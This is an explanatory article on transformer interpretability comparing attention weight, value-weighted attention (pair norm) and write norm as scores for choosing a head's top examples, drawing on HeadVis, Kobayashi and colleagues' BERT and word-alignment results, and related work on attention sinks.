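# Choosing examples for an attention head: attention weight, value-weighted attention or the size of the head's output

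## What an attention head computes, and three ways to score an example

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another. When a model has to continue "Anna put down the phone, and then", a head may carry "Anna" forward to the point where the model predicts the next word. Even a small model has many heads. Qwen 3.5 0.8B has 192, with 8 in each of its 24 layers (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

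Training sets the numbers inside an attention head, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the head does. A common way to start is to run the model over a large body of text, score every example for that head, and read the highest-scoring ones (the head's "top examples").

Choosing examples requires a score, and researchers have used several. One is the attention weight, which is the share of its attention that the head gives to a particular token. Another multiplies that weight by the size of the vector the head reads from the token. A third is the size of the vector the head adds to the model's running computation. Because of how a head computes its output, these scores can rank different examples highest, in which case two careful readers may describe the same head differently.

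### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). *HeadVis*, their paper on Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads, also describes a head that attends from the second piece back to the first in both cases.

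The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the "residual stream" and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Most layers contain feedforward blocks, which work on one position at a time, and attention heads, which connect positions.

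The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream. In the usual description, a transformer stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the two descriptions are equivalent. Without this split, it would make little sense to ask how large one head's contribution is.

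### From queries and keys to the head's write

To compute its output at position i, an attention head starts from x_i, the residual stream at that position after the rescaling (layer normalization) that modern models apply before each block. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query vector, and it multiplies x_j at each position j by a matrix W_K to get a key vector. In GPT-like models, j runs only over position i and earlier positions, because the model is not allowed to use later text.

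The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension, gives a raw score for that pair of positions. Softmax then exponentiates the raw scores and divides each exponential by their sum. The results are the attention weights a_ij, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each query position i. Each weight is therefore a share of the total, and it depends on the other keys' raw scores as well as its own key's. For example, two keys with raw scores of 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 2, both weights become 0.5, although the first score hasn't changed.

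A separate calculation determines what the head moves. At each key position, the head computes a value vector, x_j W_V + b_V, where b_V is a constant vector (a "bias") that many recent models leave out. It averages the value vectors using the attention weights, then multiplies the average by its output matrix W_O, which gives the result the same number of dimensions as the residual stream.

Because matrix multiplication is linear, the head could equally well apply W_O to each value vector first and average afterwards. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write the output in a form that makes the separate contributions visible:

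w_i = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here w_i is the head's write at position i, the vector it adds to the residual stream there. The transformed value f(x_j) is what the head would add if position j received all the attention. Every write is thus a weighted average of transformed values. (The bias contributes the same vector, b_V W_O, to every write, since the weights sum to 1.)

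The equation's two factors come from different matrices. The QK side of the head, W_Q and W_K, produces the weights a_ij, which determine where the information comes from. The OV side, W_V and W_O, produces f(x_j), which determines what information arrives. Elhage and colleagues show that the two sides are separable with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In the simplified attention-only models they study, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and computing it requires the OV matrices but no further use of the QK matrices.

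The division also limits what a head can do. In one of their examples, a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The same head must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it attends to "keep" in all four cases and the query position can only scale the vector f("keep").

The scores can differ, first, because a large weight in the equation need not fall on a large transformed value. The two can even be inversely related, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for separators and punctuation in the older language model BERT.

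### The three scores

**Attention weight, a_ij.** This belongs to a pair of positions and depends on the QK side alone.

The **pair norm**, a_ij‖f(x_j)‖, is the length of the one term that position j adds to the sum. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the pair norm as a replacement for the attention weight alone. It now has several names, including value-weighted attention in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's *Contribution Weights* (2026) and attention output norm in the work of Luger and colleagues. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) starts with a matrix of attention weights that has a row for each query position and a column for each key position. It then multiplies each column by the length of that key's transformed value, which gives an adjusted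 matrix whose entries are the pair norms.

The **write norm**, ‖w_i‖, is the length of the whole sum. It is computed per query position rather than per pair, so a high write norm alone isn't enough to tell which token was responsible.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone point out that a weighted sum of vectors depends on the weights, the lengths of the vectors, and how far the vectors point the same way. The attention weight depends only on the weights, the pair norm depends on the weights and lengths, and the write norm depends on all three. Two terms of length 3 and 4 add up to a write of length 7 if they point the same way, 5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The write norm can never exceed the sum of the pair norms, but it can be much smaller.

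Even if a head's transformed values were all identical, the simpler scores would not match the write norm. If the transformed values all had the same length, ranking pairs by pair norm and by attention weight would give the same order. If they also had the same direction, every write would be identical, because a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. The write norm would then be the same at every position, however much the attention weights varied. In any head, an attention weight measures a key's share of one query's attention, whereas a write norm measures the size of the head's output.

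Some papers measure the length of a head's output before the output matrix W_O, and others measure it after. Since W_O can stretch some directions and shrink others, the two lengths can rank examples differently. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) measures it before W_O, partly because W_O can make the contributions of different heads cancel. It tested how many heads can be removed without losing more than 1% accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and the two definitions gave comparable results on three models. The write norm defined above is measured after W_O, because that is the vector that reaches the residual stream.

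### Pairs, positions and passages

An "example" can be a token pair, such as "776" attending to "1", or a query position, meaning one token together with everything before it that the head draws on. It can also be a whole passage, which is what people usually read. Each pair has its own attention weight and pair norm, and a passage of 100 tokens has 5,050 permitted pairs. To rank passages by either measure, you have to reduce the scores for all of a passage's pairs to one number.

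Scores based on attention weights usually use the maximum. HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues describe, scores each passage by its largest attention weight and groups passages by that score. Within a passage, it colours each token by the largest weight the token gives as a query, and a keystroke switches to the largest weight it receives as a key. The notes to Anthropic's *headvis*, the public code for the tool, describe ten bands of passages, from the highest-scoring tenth to the lowest, so a reader can also see lower-scoring passages.

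According to the same notes, the maximum should exclude the first row and first column of the attention matrix. In a GPT-like model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its weight there is always 1, and including the first row would make every passage tie for the top score. The first column is excluded because the first token is often an attention sink, which receives heavy attention though it carries little meaning.

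A mean over all pairs works badly for attention weights. The weights add up to 1 at each query position, so in a passage of L tokens they add up to L. There are L(L+1)/2 permitted pairs, so the mean is 2/(L+1) whatever the head does, or 0.02 for 99 tokens. Ranking passages by this mean would sort them by length. Means over only some of the pairs are more informative. For example, HeadVis also lists the query and key tokens with the highest mean attention for each head.

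Write norms do not have this problem because their total is not fixed. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score each passage by the mean length of a head's output vector over the passage's tokens, measured before the output matrix and excluding the special token at the start. They were looking for heads whose output grows with how story-like a text is, rather than collecting top examples, so they correlated this score with ratings of 13,530 short passages. The mean suits that search because a head that responds to narrative in general should be somewhat active throughout a story, and a maximum would discard most of that activity.

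Ranking passages by the maximum instead of the mean can reverse the order of the top examples. Suppose a head's write norm is 10 at one position in a 100-token passage and 0 everywhere else, while in another passage it is 1 throughout. The first passage ranks higher by the maximum (10 versus 1) but lower by the mean (0.1 versus 1). A published ranking therefore depends on both the score and the reduction used to combine it across positions.

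### One head, three winners

The example below uses an invented head to keep the numbers small. All the head's transformed values lie along one line, so each can be written as a positive or negative number whose absolute value is its length. Three query positions, P, Q and R, each attend to two tokens.

| Query position | Attention weights | Transformed values | Largest attention weight | Largest pair norm | Write norm |
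|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.1 and 2 | **0.95** | 0.1 | 0.195 |
| Q | 0.5 and 0.5 | +3 and −3 | 0.5 | **1.5** | 0 |
| R | 0.6 and 0.4 | 2 and 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | **2** |

P has the highest attention weight because 0.95 of its attention goes to one token. That token's transformed value is only 0.1, so it supplies 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The other token gets 0.05 of the attention, but its transformed value is 2, so it supplies slightly more, 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Attention weight and pair norm therefore rank even P's two tokens in opposite orders.

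Q has the largest pair norm. Each of its tokens supplies a term of length 1.5, larger than any single term at P or R. But the terms have opposite signs and cancel, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream. Summing the pair norms at each position would still rank Q first, with 3 against 2 for R.

R doesn't rank first on either pair score, because its attention is fairly evenly divided and its larger term is 1.2. But its two terms point in the same direction, so they add up to a write of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, about ten times the write at P. Real transformed values have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so exact cancellation like that at Q would be very unlikely, but partial cancellation and partial reinforcement are more plausible.

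Suppose that a large corpus contains thousands of positions like each of these, and that someone reads only the top ten. If the positions are ranked by attention weight, all ten will look like P, and the reader will probably build an explanation around a token that supplies less than half of a small write. Ranking by write norm will give ten positions like R, and the reader will have no reason to suspect that the head ever singles out one token. A short list can also miss a known behaviour when nothing is wrong with the score. Luger and colleagues looked at a head that earlier work had tied to answering multiple-choice questions and found no such questions among its top examples, which they attributed to their rarity in the dataset. The choice of score can hide other behaviours, and most readers do not make that choice themselves. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring the insides of models,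 now offers HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, and HeadVis orders passages by maximum attention weight.

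## The case for ranking by attention weight

Attention weights show directly which tokens a head connects. If a head at "776" gives "1" a weight of 0.95, only 0.05 of its attention from that position is left for all other tokens. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, so 0.95 means the same share of attention in any head of any model. Vector lengths are harder to compare, because a write norm of 5 might be large in one layer and small in another, depending on how long the other vectors in the residual stream are. The weight is also simple to obtain, since it requires only the attention matrix.

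### Where a head looks

The main argument for ranking by attention weight is that the hard part of explaining a head is usually explaining where it attends. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues separate where information moves from what information moves, and they consider the core remaining problem to be why models attend where they do. Their example is a multiple-choice question, in which the interesting part is how the model selects the option it attends to. If they are right, ranking by attention weight selects examples using the part of the head's behavior that most needs explaining. The weights don't show why the head attended where it did, but a list of clear cases is a reasonable place to start.

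Experiments also provide evidence that a description of where heads attend captures something the model uses. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, ran several models on short, simple stories and kept the top 2.5% of each head's attention weights. They gave these to another language model as a list of token pairs and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the head's whole attention matrix from the text alone. They then replaced the head's matrix in the original model with the program's, leaving the OV side unchanged. They started with the best-matched heads, and with a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by an average of as little as 16%.

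Giving heads programs of the wrong kind raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. That was worse than deleting the same heads, so pointing a head at the wrong tokens can do more damage than removing it.

The 16% is less impressive than it looks, because many of the well-matched programs simply send attention to the first token. In TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model, replacing heads with programs worked no better than deleting them until about a quarter of the heads had been removed. Hayes and colleagues infer that the first heads replaced were mostly attention sinks that contributed little. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, the programs beat deletion at every level tested.

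For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best-matching program was written for a different head. This suggests that a first description based on a head's highest weights is often rough. It doesn't show that the examples were bad, because the best program in a large library will often match a head better than a single attempt does.

Jermyn and colleagues also have evidence against studying where a head attends separately from what it moves. They modeled an attention layer with "features", learned components each meant to capture one pattern. Some features jointly captured what information to move and how to move it. Others captured only what was present at a token, and the model's heads then moved them. In one comparison, the joint features looked somewhat cleaner. In another, the features learned without regard to attention were substantially harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that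 where a head attends and what it moves are probably coupled and that researchers should study them together, though they describe the work as preliminary. Their finding is a good reason to look beyond the attention weights, but a weaker reason not to use them for choosing which passages to read.

### How HeadVis ranks passages

HeadVis, Anthropic's tool from May 2026, uses attention weights to rank passages when it sorts them into tenths. Luger and colleagues also compute every summary metric for a head from its attention matrix, three from the scores before softmax and the rest from the weights after it. The tool uses a head's query, key and output vectors only for a separate set of scatter plots.

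A typical session starts with a plot of all the heads, from which the user picks one that is extreme on some metric, such as the induction score. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has reached "A" again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the probability that "B" comes next. The induction score is the average attention weight from repeated tokens to the tokens that followed their earlier occurrences. The user then reads the chosen head's passages and hovers over tokens to see where each one attends.

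Neuronpedia made this routine available to more people in June 2026 with its own HeadVis pages, all built from one public text collection. To demonstrate the routine, Lin and Chanin sorted the heads of a Qwen model by induction score and opened one of the top heads on a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". At each token of the name, the head attends to the token that followed it the last time the name appeared.

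Finding a head in a larger model requires some kind of filter. Neuronpedia's page for *Llama3.3-70B-IT* covers 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64) and offers four metrics for finding one: induction score, attention to the previous token, attention to the token itself, and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. All four come from the attention matrix, so a visitor who uses them relies on attention weights twice, first to find a head and then to find its passages. A head with an ordinary attention pattern but an unusual output is unlikely to turn up at either step.

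### A head that matches rhymes

One of the heads that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 illustrates this ranking well. One of its high-ranking passages was a poem, in which some of the attention was ordinary induction, such as from a second "I'm" to the token that had followed the first. But the highest weight in the passage was from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so the head could not have been continuing an earlier occurrence of the word.

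To find out why, Luger and colleagues broke the raw attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. The leading pair matched an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. They broke down the head's output in the same way, and the leading term read a line break and promoted a line break, as in a literal induction head. The head therefore follows the usual induction routine but matches on sound, which they call "fuzzy" induction. They found other fuzzy heads that match translations, antonyms, kinship terms, or items in the same place in two lists.

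The rhyme head is unusual only on the QK side. A researcher who looked only at what it writes would see that it promotes a line break, but not that rhyme is involved. The induction score wouldn't have helped either, because it counts only exact repeats of a token. The clue was a large attention weight between two tokens with no obvious connection, and ranking by attention weight put a passage with such a pair near the top.

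### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work on how the model decides where to break lines had identified another head, which attends from one line break to the previous one. It contributes to computing the line's width, with the help of character-counting heads in the layer before. When Luger and colleagues opened this head in HeadVis, they found that it also attends from the second part of a split year to the first, and does the same for split words. These three behaviours accounted for most of the passages they read. Researchers studying only line-breaking would have had little reason to look for the other two.

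The passages were less useful for finding the limits of a behaviour. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and both the examples and the feature analysis suggested that the head handled all of these years. When Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

Top examples are poor at revealing a gap like this because they are the cases where the head does attend. Lower-ranked passages help only a little. For example, if a passage contains "1992" and also a long word that the tokenizer splits, the word alone can give the passage a high maximum attention weight, so the head's failure to respond to "1992" doesn't affect the ranking.

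Both heads are also fairly easy cases. Luger and colleagues had more trouble with two middle-layer heads, one involved in selecting answers and the other in avoiding matches within a set. It was less clear from the tokens why these heads attended as they did.

### A second score inside the same tool

HeadVis also plots each head's vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If a head has several behaviours, its vectors may form separate clusters on the plot. For these plots, Luger and colleagues choose the token pairs with the highest attention output norm, another name for the pair norm, rather than those with the highest attention weight.

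They make separate plots of the query vectors, the key vectors and each pair's output, which is the transformed value multiplied by its attention weight. A likely reason for the change of score is that pairs with tiny outputs would all sit close to zero on the output plot, so they wouldn't show anything about different kinds of output.

HeadVis uses attention weight to find passages in which a person can see which tokens the head connects. To check whether connections that look different also differ in the head's vectors, it selects examples by a score that includes the size of what the head moves. This difference in use suggests that attention weight is not meant as a general measure of what matters in a head.

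The two selections can differ. A pair with a weight of 0.95 and a transformed value near zero can put its passage in the top tenth, but it will not appear in the plots. A pair with a weight of 0.2 and a very long transformed value may appear in the plots even though its passage ranks low. Someone who reads only the passages will overrate the first pair and may never see the second.

For the line-width head, the selections agreed. The years, split words and line breaks from the passages also appeared among the pairs with high output norms, and they formed distinct clusters in all three plots. It is therefore unlikely that in any of the three behaviours the head attends heavily but moves almost nothing, which the attention weights alone could not have ruled out. Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, since vectors can separate on a plot in ways that make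 no difference to the head. Still, the agreement between the two scores strengthens the case for three behaviours.

### Exemplar sentences in GPT-2

Ranking passages by their largest attention weight goes back at least to Vig and Belinkov's *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019). They ran GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia. For each head, they ranked the sentences by the largest weight between any two tokens and called the top ones exemplar sentences.

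Some of the results were very specific. One head in layer 10 attends from an acronym to the phrase it stands for. In a sentence about the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), its strongest attention is from "AM" to "Safety", which supplies the acronym's next letter. A head in layer 11 attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", and another attends from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun.

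Vig and Belinkov suggest a purpose for each of these heads. They suggest that the comma head, for instance, probably helps the model predict the state or country that comes next. This is plausible, but it is based on the sentences and on what GPT-2 was trained to do. The weights alone show only that the head attended to "Marietta". Most of the heads also captured several kinds of pattern, so these examples make them look tidier than they were. For the comma head, the paper prints the sentences ranked first, third and fourth but omits the second.

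In 2019, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence on average, and over 97% in some heads. They called this "null attention", because attention seemed to go there by default when no other token was relevant to the head, and excluded it from their analysis. HeadVis skips both the first row and the first column, but in a GPT-like model this has the same effect as skipping only the first column, since the only nonzero entry in the first row is also in the first column. Neither rule excludes an attention sink elsewhere in the passage.

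After excluding the first token, a researcher has to decide whether to rescale the remaining weights. Suppose a token's attention weights are 0.97 on the first token, 0.02 on another token and 0.01 on a third. Without rescaling, the largest remaining weight is 0.02, so that pair of tokens ranks near the bottom. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises the 0.02 to 0.67, which makes the connection look strong.

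Vig and Belinkov left the weights unchanged for most of their analysis, but rescaled them to measure how widely a head spreads its attention. For that measure, they excluded any token that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a tool for viewing queries and keys from many sentences at once, lets users hide the first token and rescales the remaining weights. Rescaling helps users see faint patterns within a sentence, but it would be a poor choice for ranking passages, because a passage could then rank first even if the head gave almost all its attention to the first token.

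Yeh and colleagues left value vectors to future work because it was unclear how to show them alongside queries and keys. The output plots in HeadVis are one way to address this, although the passages are still ordered by attention weight.

### Ties at the top

Many passages can reach the maximum weight of 1, and then the ranking barely distinguishes them, as happens for some heads. Hayes and colleagues print part of the data for a head in GPT-2's first layer that mostly attends from each token to itself. In a sentence of about a dozen tokens, the top quarter of the listed weights range from 0.999 to 1.000, and the next quarter start at 0.993. The highest weight is still 1.000 if the first token is left out, because a later word also has that weight on itself. Nearly every sentence would probably score about the same for this head.

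Ties are more common with long passages, because the maximum is taken over more pairs. The sentences in Vig and Belinkov's study averaged about 28 tokens. A 28-token passage has 378 permitted pairs outside the first column, and a 500-token passage has 124,750. A head that is sharply focused only once in every few thousand pairs will therefore reach the ceiling in most long passages but in few short sentences.

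Exact ties may be rare with enough decimal places, but near-ties cause much the same problem. With two keys, a gap of 7 between their raw scores gives the larger one a weight of 0.9991, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. These weights differ by less than a thousandth, so the head's output will usually be almost the same. Ranking by the gap would spread the numbers out but leave the order unchanged, since a larger gap always means a larger weight. The order of the very highest-ranked passages may therefore reflect differences with no practical effect.

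How much this matters depends on the head. One of the heads Vig and Belinkov studied attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. It scored 0.004 on their 0-to-1 measure of how much a head's attention varies between inputs. Its passages will be close to tied, but any ten of them will lead a reader to the right conclusion. Here, the tie is itself a sign that the head does the same thing everywhere.

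Ties do more harm when a head has several behaviours. If a head's attention weight reaches 0.9999 on split words and 0.99 on dates, and a fifth of all passages contain a split word, those passages will fill the top two tenths of the ranking. A reader who stops there won't learn about the dates, even though the head attends to them almost as strongly.

Sampling from the whole range is a better remedy than sorting the top more finely. Hayes and colleagues list weights from each quarter of the range when they describe a head to the model that writes the programs, and the tenths in HeadVis serve the same purpose for a human reader. In the imagined case, passages with dates would start to appear in the third tenth from the top. Neuronpedia also shows how a head's maximum weights are distributed, so a visitor can check whether most passages have weights near 1 before drawing conclusions from their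 order.

Sampling from the tied examples does not identify the ones in which the head transfers a lot of information. Two pairs can both have a weight of 0.999, and so rank equally by attention weight, even if one transformed value is a hundred times as long as the other.

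## The case for multiplying attention by the size of what it fetches

When two token pairs have the same attention weight, the pair norm ranks the one with the longer transformed value higher. Kobayashi and colleagues made the case for this score in 2020. People who read the largest attention weight as the largest contribution assume that the transformed values have about the same length. If one token's transformed value is close to zero, the head can give that token nearly all its attention and still add almost nothing.

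In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that separator tokens in BERT receive very heavy attention, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions of masked words. This would make sense if the separators' transformed value vectors were short.

Kobayashi and colleagues also argue that some gradient-based methods, like attention weights, leave out the size of the input. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. If b = ka, the gradient of b with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a. With k = 0.9 and a = 0.01, the gradient is 0.9, but a contributes only 0.009. In an attention head, the attention weight corresponds to k and the transformed value corresponds to a.

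### How much the lengths vary in BERT

The argument matters in practice only if transformed values differ in length. To check whether they do, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Each sequence held two consecutive paragraphs and averaged 122 tokens, including a [CLS] token at the start and a [SEP] token after each paragraph.

For each head, they divided the standard deviation of the lengths by the mean length (the "coefficient of variation"). This averaged 0.22 over all heads, so a typical transformed value was between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as its head's mean. The full range was much wider, from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head and from 1.35 to 6.15 even in the least variable one.

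Most of this variation comes from the head's own matrices. The lengths of the vectors entering the heads had an average coefficient of variation of 0.12. But in every head Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the value and output matrices together stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. A transformed value's length therefore depends partly on whether the token carries information that the head amplifies, which the attention weight doesn't measure.

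They then used rank correlation to compare weights with lengths for different kinds of token. Rank correlation runs from −1, when two orderings are exact opposites, to 1, when they are the same.

| Token receiving attention | Rank correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| Other tokens | −0.06 |

At [SEP], large attention weights tend to go with short transformed values, so the two largely cancel. Special tokens and punctuation had very large attention weights, but their pair norms were generally small. Kobayashi and colleagues took this as support for Clark and colleagues' guess that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing to fetch.

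The length of a transformed value also depends on how common the word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency in BERT's training data, with the most common first, and averaged each token's attention weight and length over all heads. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Rare words therefore had longer transformed values but received about as much attention as common ones. Without the special tokens, commas and periods, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, so among ordinary words the rarer ones got somewhat more attention.

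### Which examples move in the ranking

These figures suggest that replacing attention weight with the pair norm would change a BERT head's ranking most at special tokens and punctuation. Pairs with these tokens make up only about 11% of the token pairs in the study, but their weights are so large that they could take up much of a list of top examples. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it fetches moves many of these pairs down the list.

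Among other tokens, length is almost uncorrelated with attention weight (−0.06), so it neither offsets nor reinforces the weight consistently. Multiplying by length can still change the order, but usually not by much, because transformed values typically differ in length by a factor of about 1.6 (1.22 divided by 0.78), whereas attention weights can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. A pair with a weight of 0.6 will usually outrank a pair with a weight of 0.1 on either score, but pairs with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 could easily swap places.

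This changes when many weights are close to 1. If a head reaches a weight of 0.99 in thousands of passages, the pair norm will order those passages almost entirely by the length of the transformed value. In BERT, that would probably favour rare words. Someone reading the top ten passages might conclude that the head specialises in unusual names, even if it attends to common words in the same way. The length reflects a real difference in what the head moves, but it may have little to do with why the head attended.

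HeadVis leaves out the first token. The pair norm has a practical advantage over this because it lowers a sink's score wherever the sink appears, even at a separator or comma in the middle of a passage, as long as the sink's transformed value is short.

### A test on word alignment

The BERT results show that the two scores differ, but not which is better. To test that, Kobayashi and colleagues used a task with known answers, matching the words of a German sentence to the words of its English translation. They trained translation models in which some heads attend from the English text to the German sentence. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest attention weight and, separately, the one with the highest norm. They then measured the error rate of each set of choices against a reference alignment.

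Kobayashi and colleagues tried the two reasonable ways to decide which English word a choice belonged to. When the model has just read "a" and is about to produce "student", a head might attend to "ein", which matches the word the model has just read, or to "Schüler", which matches the word it is about to write. They called the first alignment with the input and the second alignment with the output. Their results are averages over five training runs.

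| Alignment | Layers | Error using attention weight | Error using norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the input | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| With the input | Mean of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| With the output | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| With the output | Mean of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |

The norm did better in all four comparisons. It also did better with eight heads per layer instead of four, where using the norm instead of the weight reduced the best-layer error from 38.7 to 26.3 for the input and from 49.3 to 43.4 for the output. Two standard word-alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Of the two best-layer results in the table, the one for the input is less certain because the weight-based error varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 3.7).

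Much of the improvement came from a sink, the end-of-sentence token, which often received heavy attention but had short transformed values. When this token had the highest score, Kobayashi and colleagues counted the English word as having no match. Using the norm avoided many of the mistakes this caused, so the test is good evidence for using the norm around sinks, but weaker evidence that the norm chooses better between two ordinary words.

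The way they combined heads also complicates the comparison. To get one answer per layer, they added up the attention weights from all the layer's heads, which counts every head equally. For the norm, they added up the weighted transformed values from all the heads and then took the length of the result, which makes heads with longer vectors count more. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from emphasizing the right heads rather than from finding the right token within each head, and only the latter would help someone choose examples for a single head.

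Another result from Kobayashi and colleagues shows a limit of the norm. They selected the single head with the highest average pair norm. Its error for alignment with the output was 87.1, far worse than the average layer's. For alignment with the input, the same selection gave errors between 23.6 and 25.7 in four of the five runs and 77.5 in the fifth. Across heads, a higher average norm went with lower error for the input and higher error for the output.

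Kobayashi and colleagues did not explain this contrast, but their other results suggest a reason. Earlier layers tended to match the word the model had just read, and later layers the word it was about to write. The layer with the highest average norm had an error of 25.0, the same as the best layer for input words. The heads with the highest norms were therefore probably matching input words, which would explain why they did badly when judged on output words. Because the norm measures how much a head moves and not what it does, the pair norm is more useful for ordering one head's examples than for finding the head responsible for a particular behaviour.

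### Before or after the output matrix

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used a similar score in interactive diagrams of small attention-only models. They called the result a "value-weighted attention pattern" and said it showed "how big a vector is moved from each position". They used it because a head sometimes attends to a default token when it finds no match, and that token's value vector is small. For example, their induction heads attend to a special first token if the current token has not appeared before. A diagram of the raw weights would show this attention as prominently as a real match.

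They used these patterns to look for induction heads in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book and then check that the heads still worked on random tokens repeated three times. For a closer look at one induction head, they still showed its raw attention, alongside its effect on the model's score for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues multiply the attention weight by the length of the value vector before the head applies its output matrix W_O. They credit Kobayashi and colleagues with the approach, but Kobayashi and colleagues use the length after W_O. Liu and colleagues cite Kobayashi's work as their motivation, but they also use the length before W_O.

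The difference matters because the length of a value vector depends on an arbitrary choice. Take any invertible matrix R, and replace W_V with W_V R and W_O with R⁻¹W_O. (If the head has a value bias, replace b_V with b_V R too.) Since R and R⁻¹ cancel, every transformed value stays the same:

(x W_V R + b_V R) R⁻¹ W_O = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

The attention weights don't change either, because they depend only on the queries and keys. So the head behaves exactly as before, but each value vector v has become vR, which may have a different length.

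Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the head gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Both vectors have length 1, so the scores before W_O are 0.2 and 0.8, and the second token ranks first. Now suppose we multiply the value vectors by R = diag(10, 1) and change W_O to cancel R. The value vectors become (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the scores become 2 and 0.8. The first token ranks first, although the head adds the same vector to the residual stream as before. Ranking by the length after W_O would give the same order both times.

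A trained model is unlikely to contain such a lopsided rescaling, because training methods often penalise large entries in the matrices, but milder distortions can still change the order. The length after W_O also has a clearer meaning, because later layers rescale the residual stream by its overall size before using it. Stretching one direction of the stream and compensating elsewhere would therefore generally change the model's behaviour.

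Measuring after W_O doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. In a model with value biases, such as BERT, each transformed value includes the constant vector b_V W_O. Moving that vector into the attention layer's output bias would leave the layer's output identical but change the transformed values.

This can affect the tokens for which the pair norm matters most. Suppose that, in one dimension, the constant is +1, a separator supplies −1 and an ordinary word supplies +1. The transformed values are then 0 and 2, so the separator seems to contribute nothing. If the constant moves to the layer's bias, they become −1 and +1, which have the same length. Kobayashi and colleagues left the layer's bias out of their analysis because a fixed vector doesn't affect how tokens interact, but they kept b_V W_O in the transformed values, although the same reasoning applies to it. BERT's short vectors at [SEP]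 therefore depend partly on this convention. The problem doesn't arise in the many recent models without value biases.

Methods for saving memory involve a similar choice. As a language model writes, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache". This cache becomes very large for long texts, so many methods discard the tokens that seem to matter least. *DropKV* (2026) scores tokens without applying W_O. With only 5% of the cache kept, its method beat one that multiplies attention weight by size after W_O, by 3.28 to 7.34 points on a long-context benchmark in three models. This suggests that a good score doesn't always need W_O, but it isn't a clean test of the value vector's length before and after W_O, because the methods also differ in how they measure size, use the attention weights and select tokens. DropKV's score is based on the distance between a value vector and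 the head's output, rather than on the value vector's own length.

### Results from GPT-like models

Unlike BERT, most current language models cannot attend to later text. Recent work on GPT-like models has found the same contrast between sinks and other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured lengths after W_O in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the first token's average score was 0.708 by attention weight but only 0.159 by pair norm. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the figures were 0.632 and 0.147.

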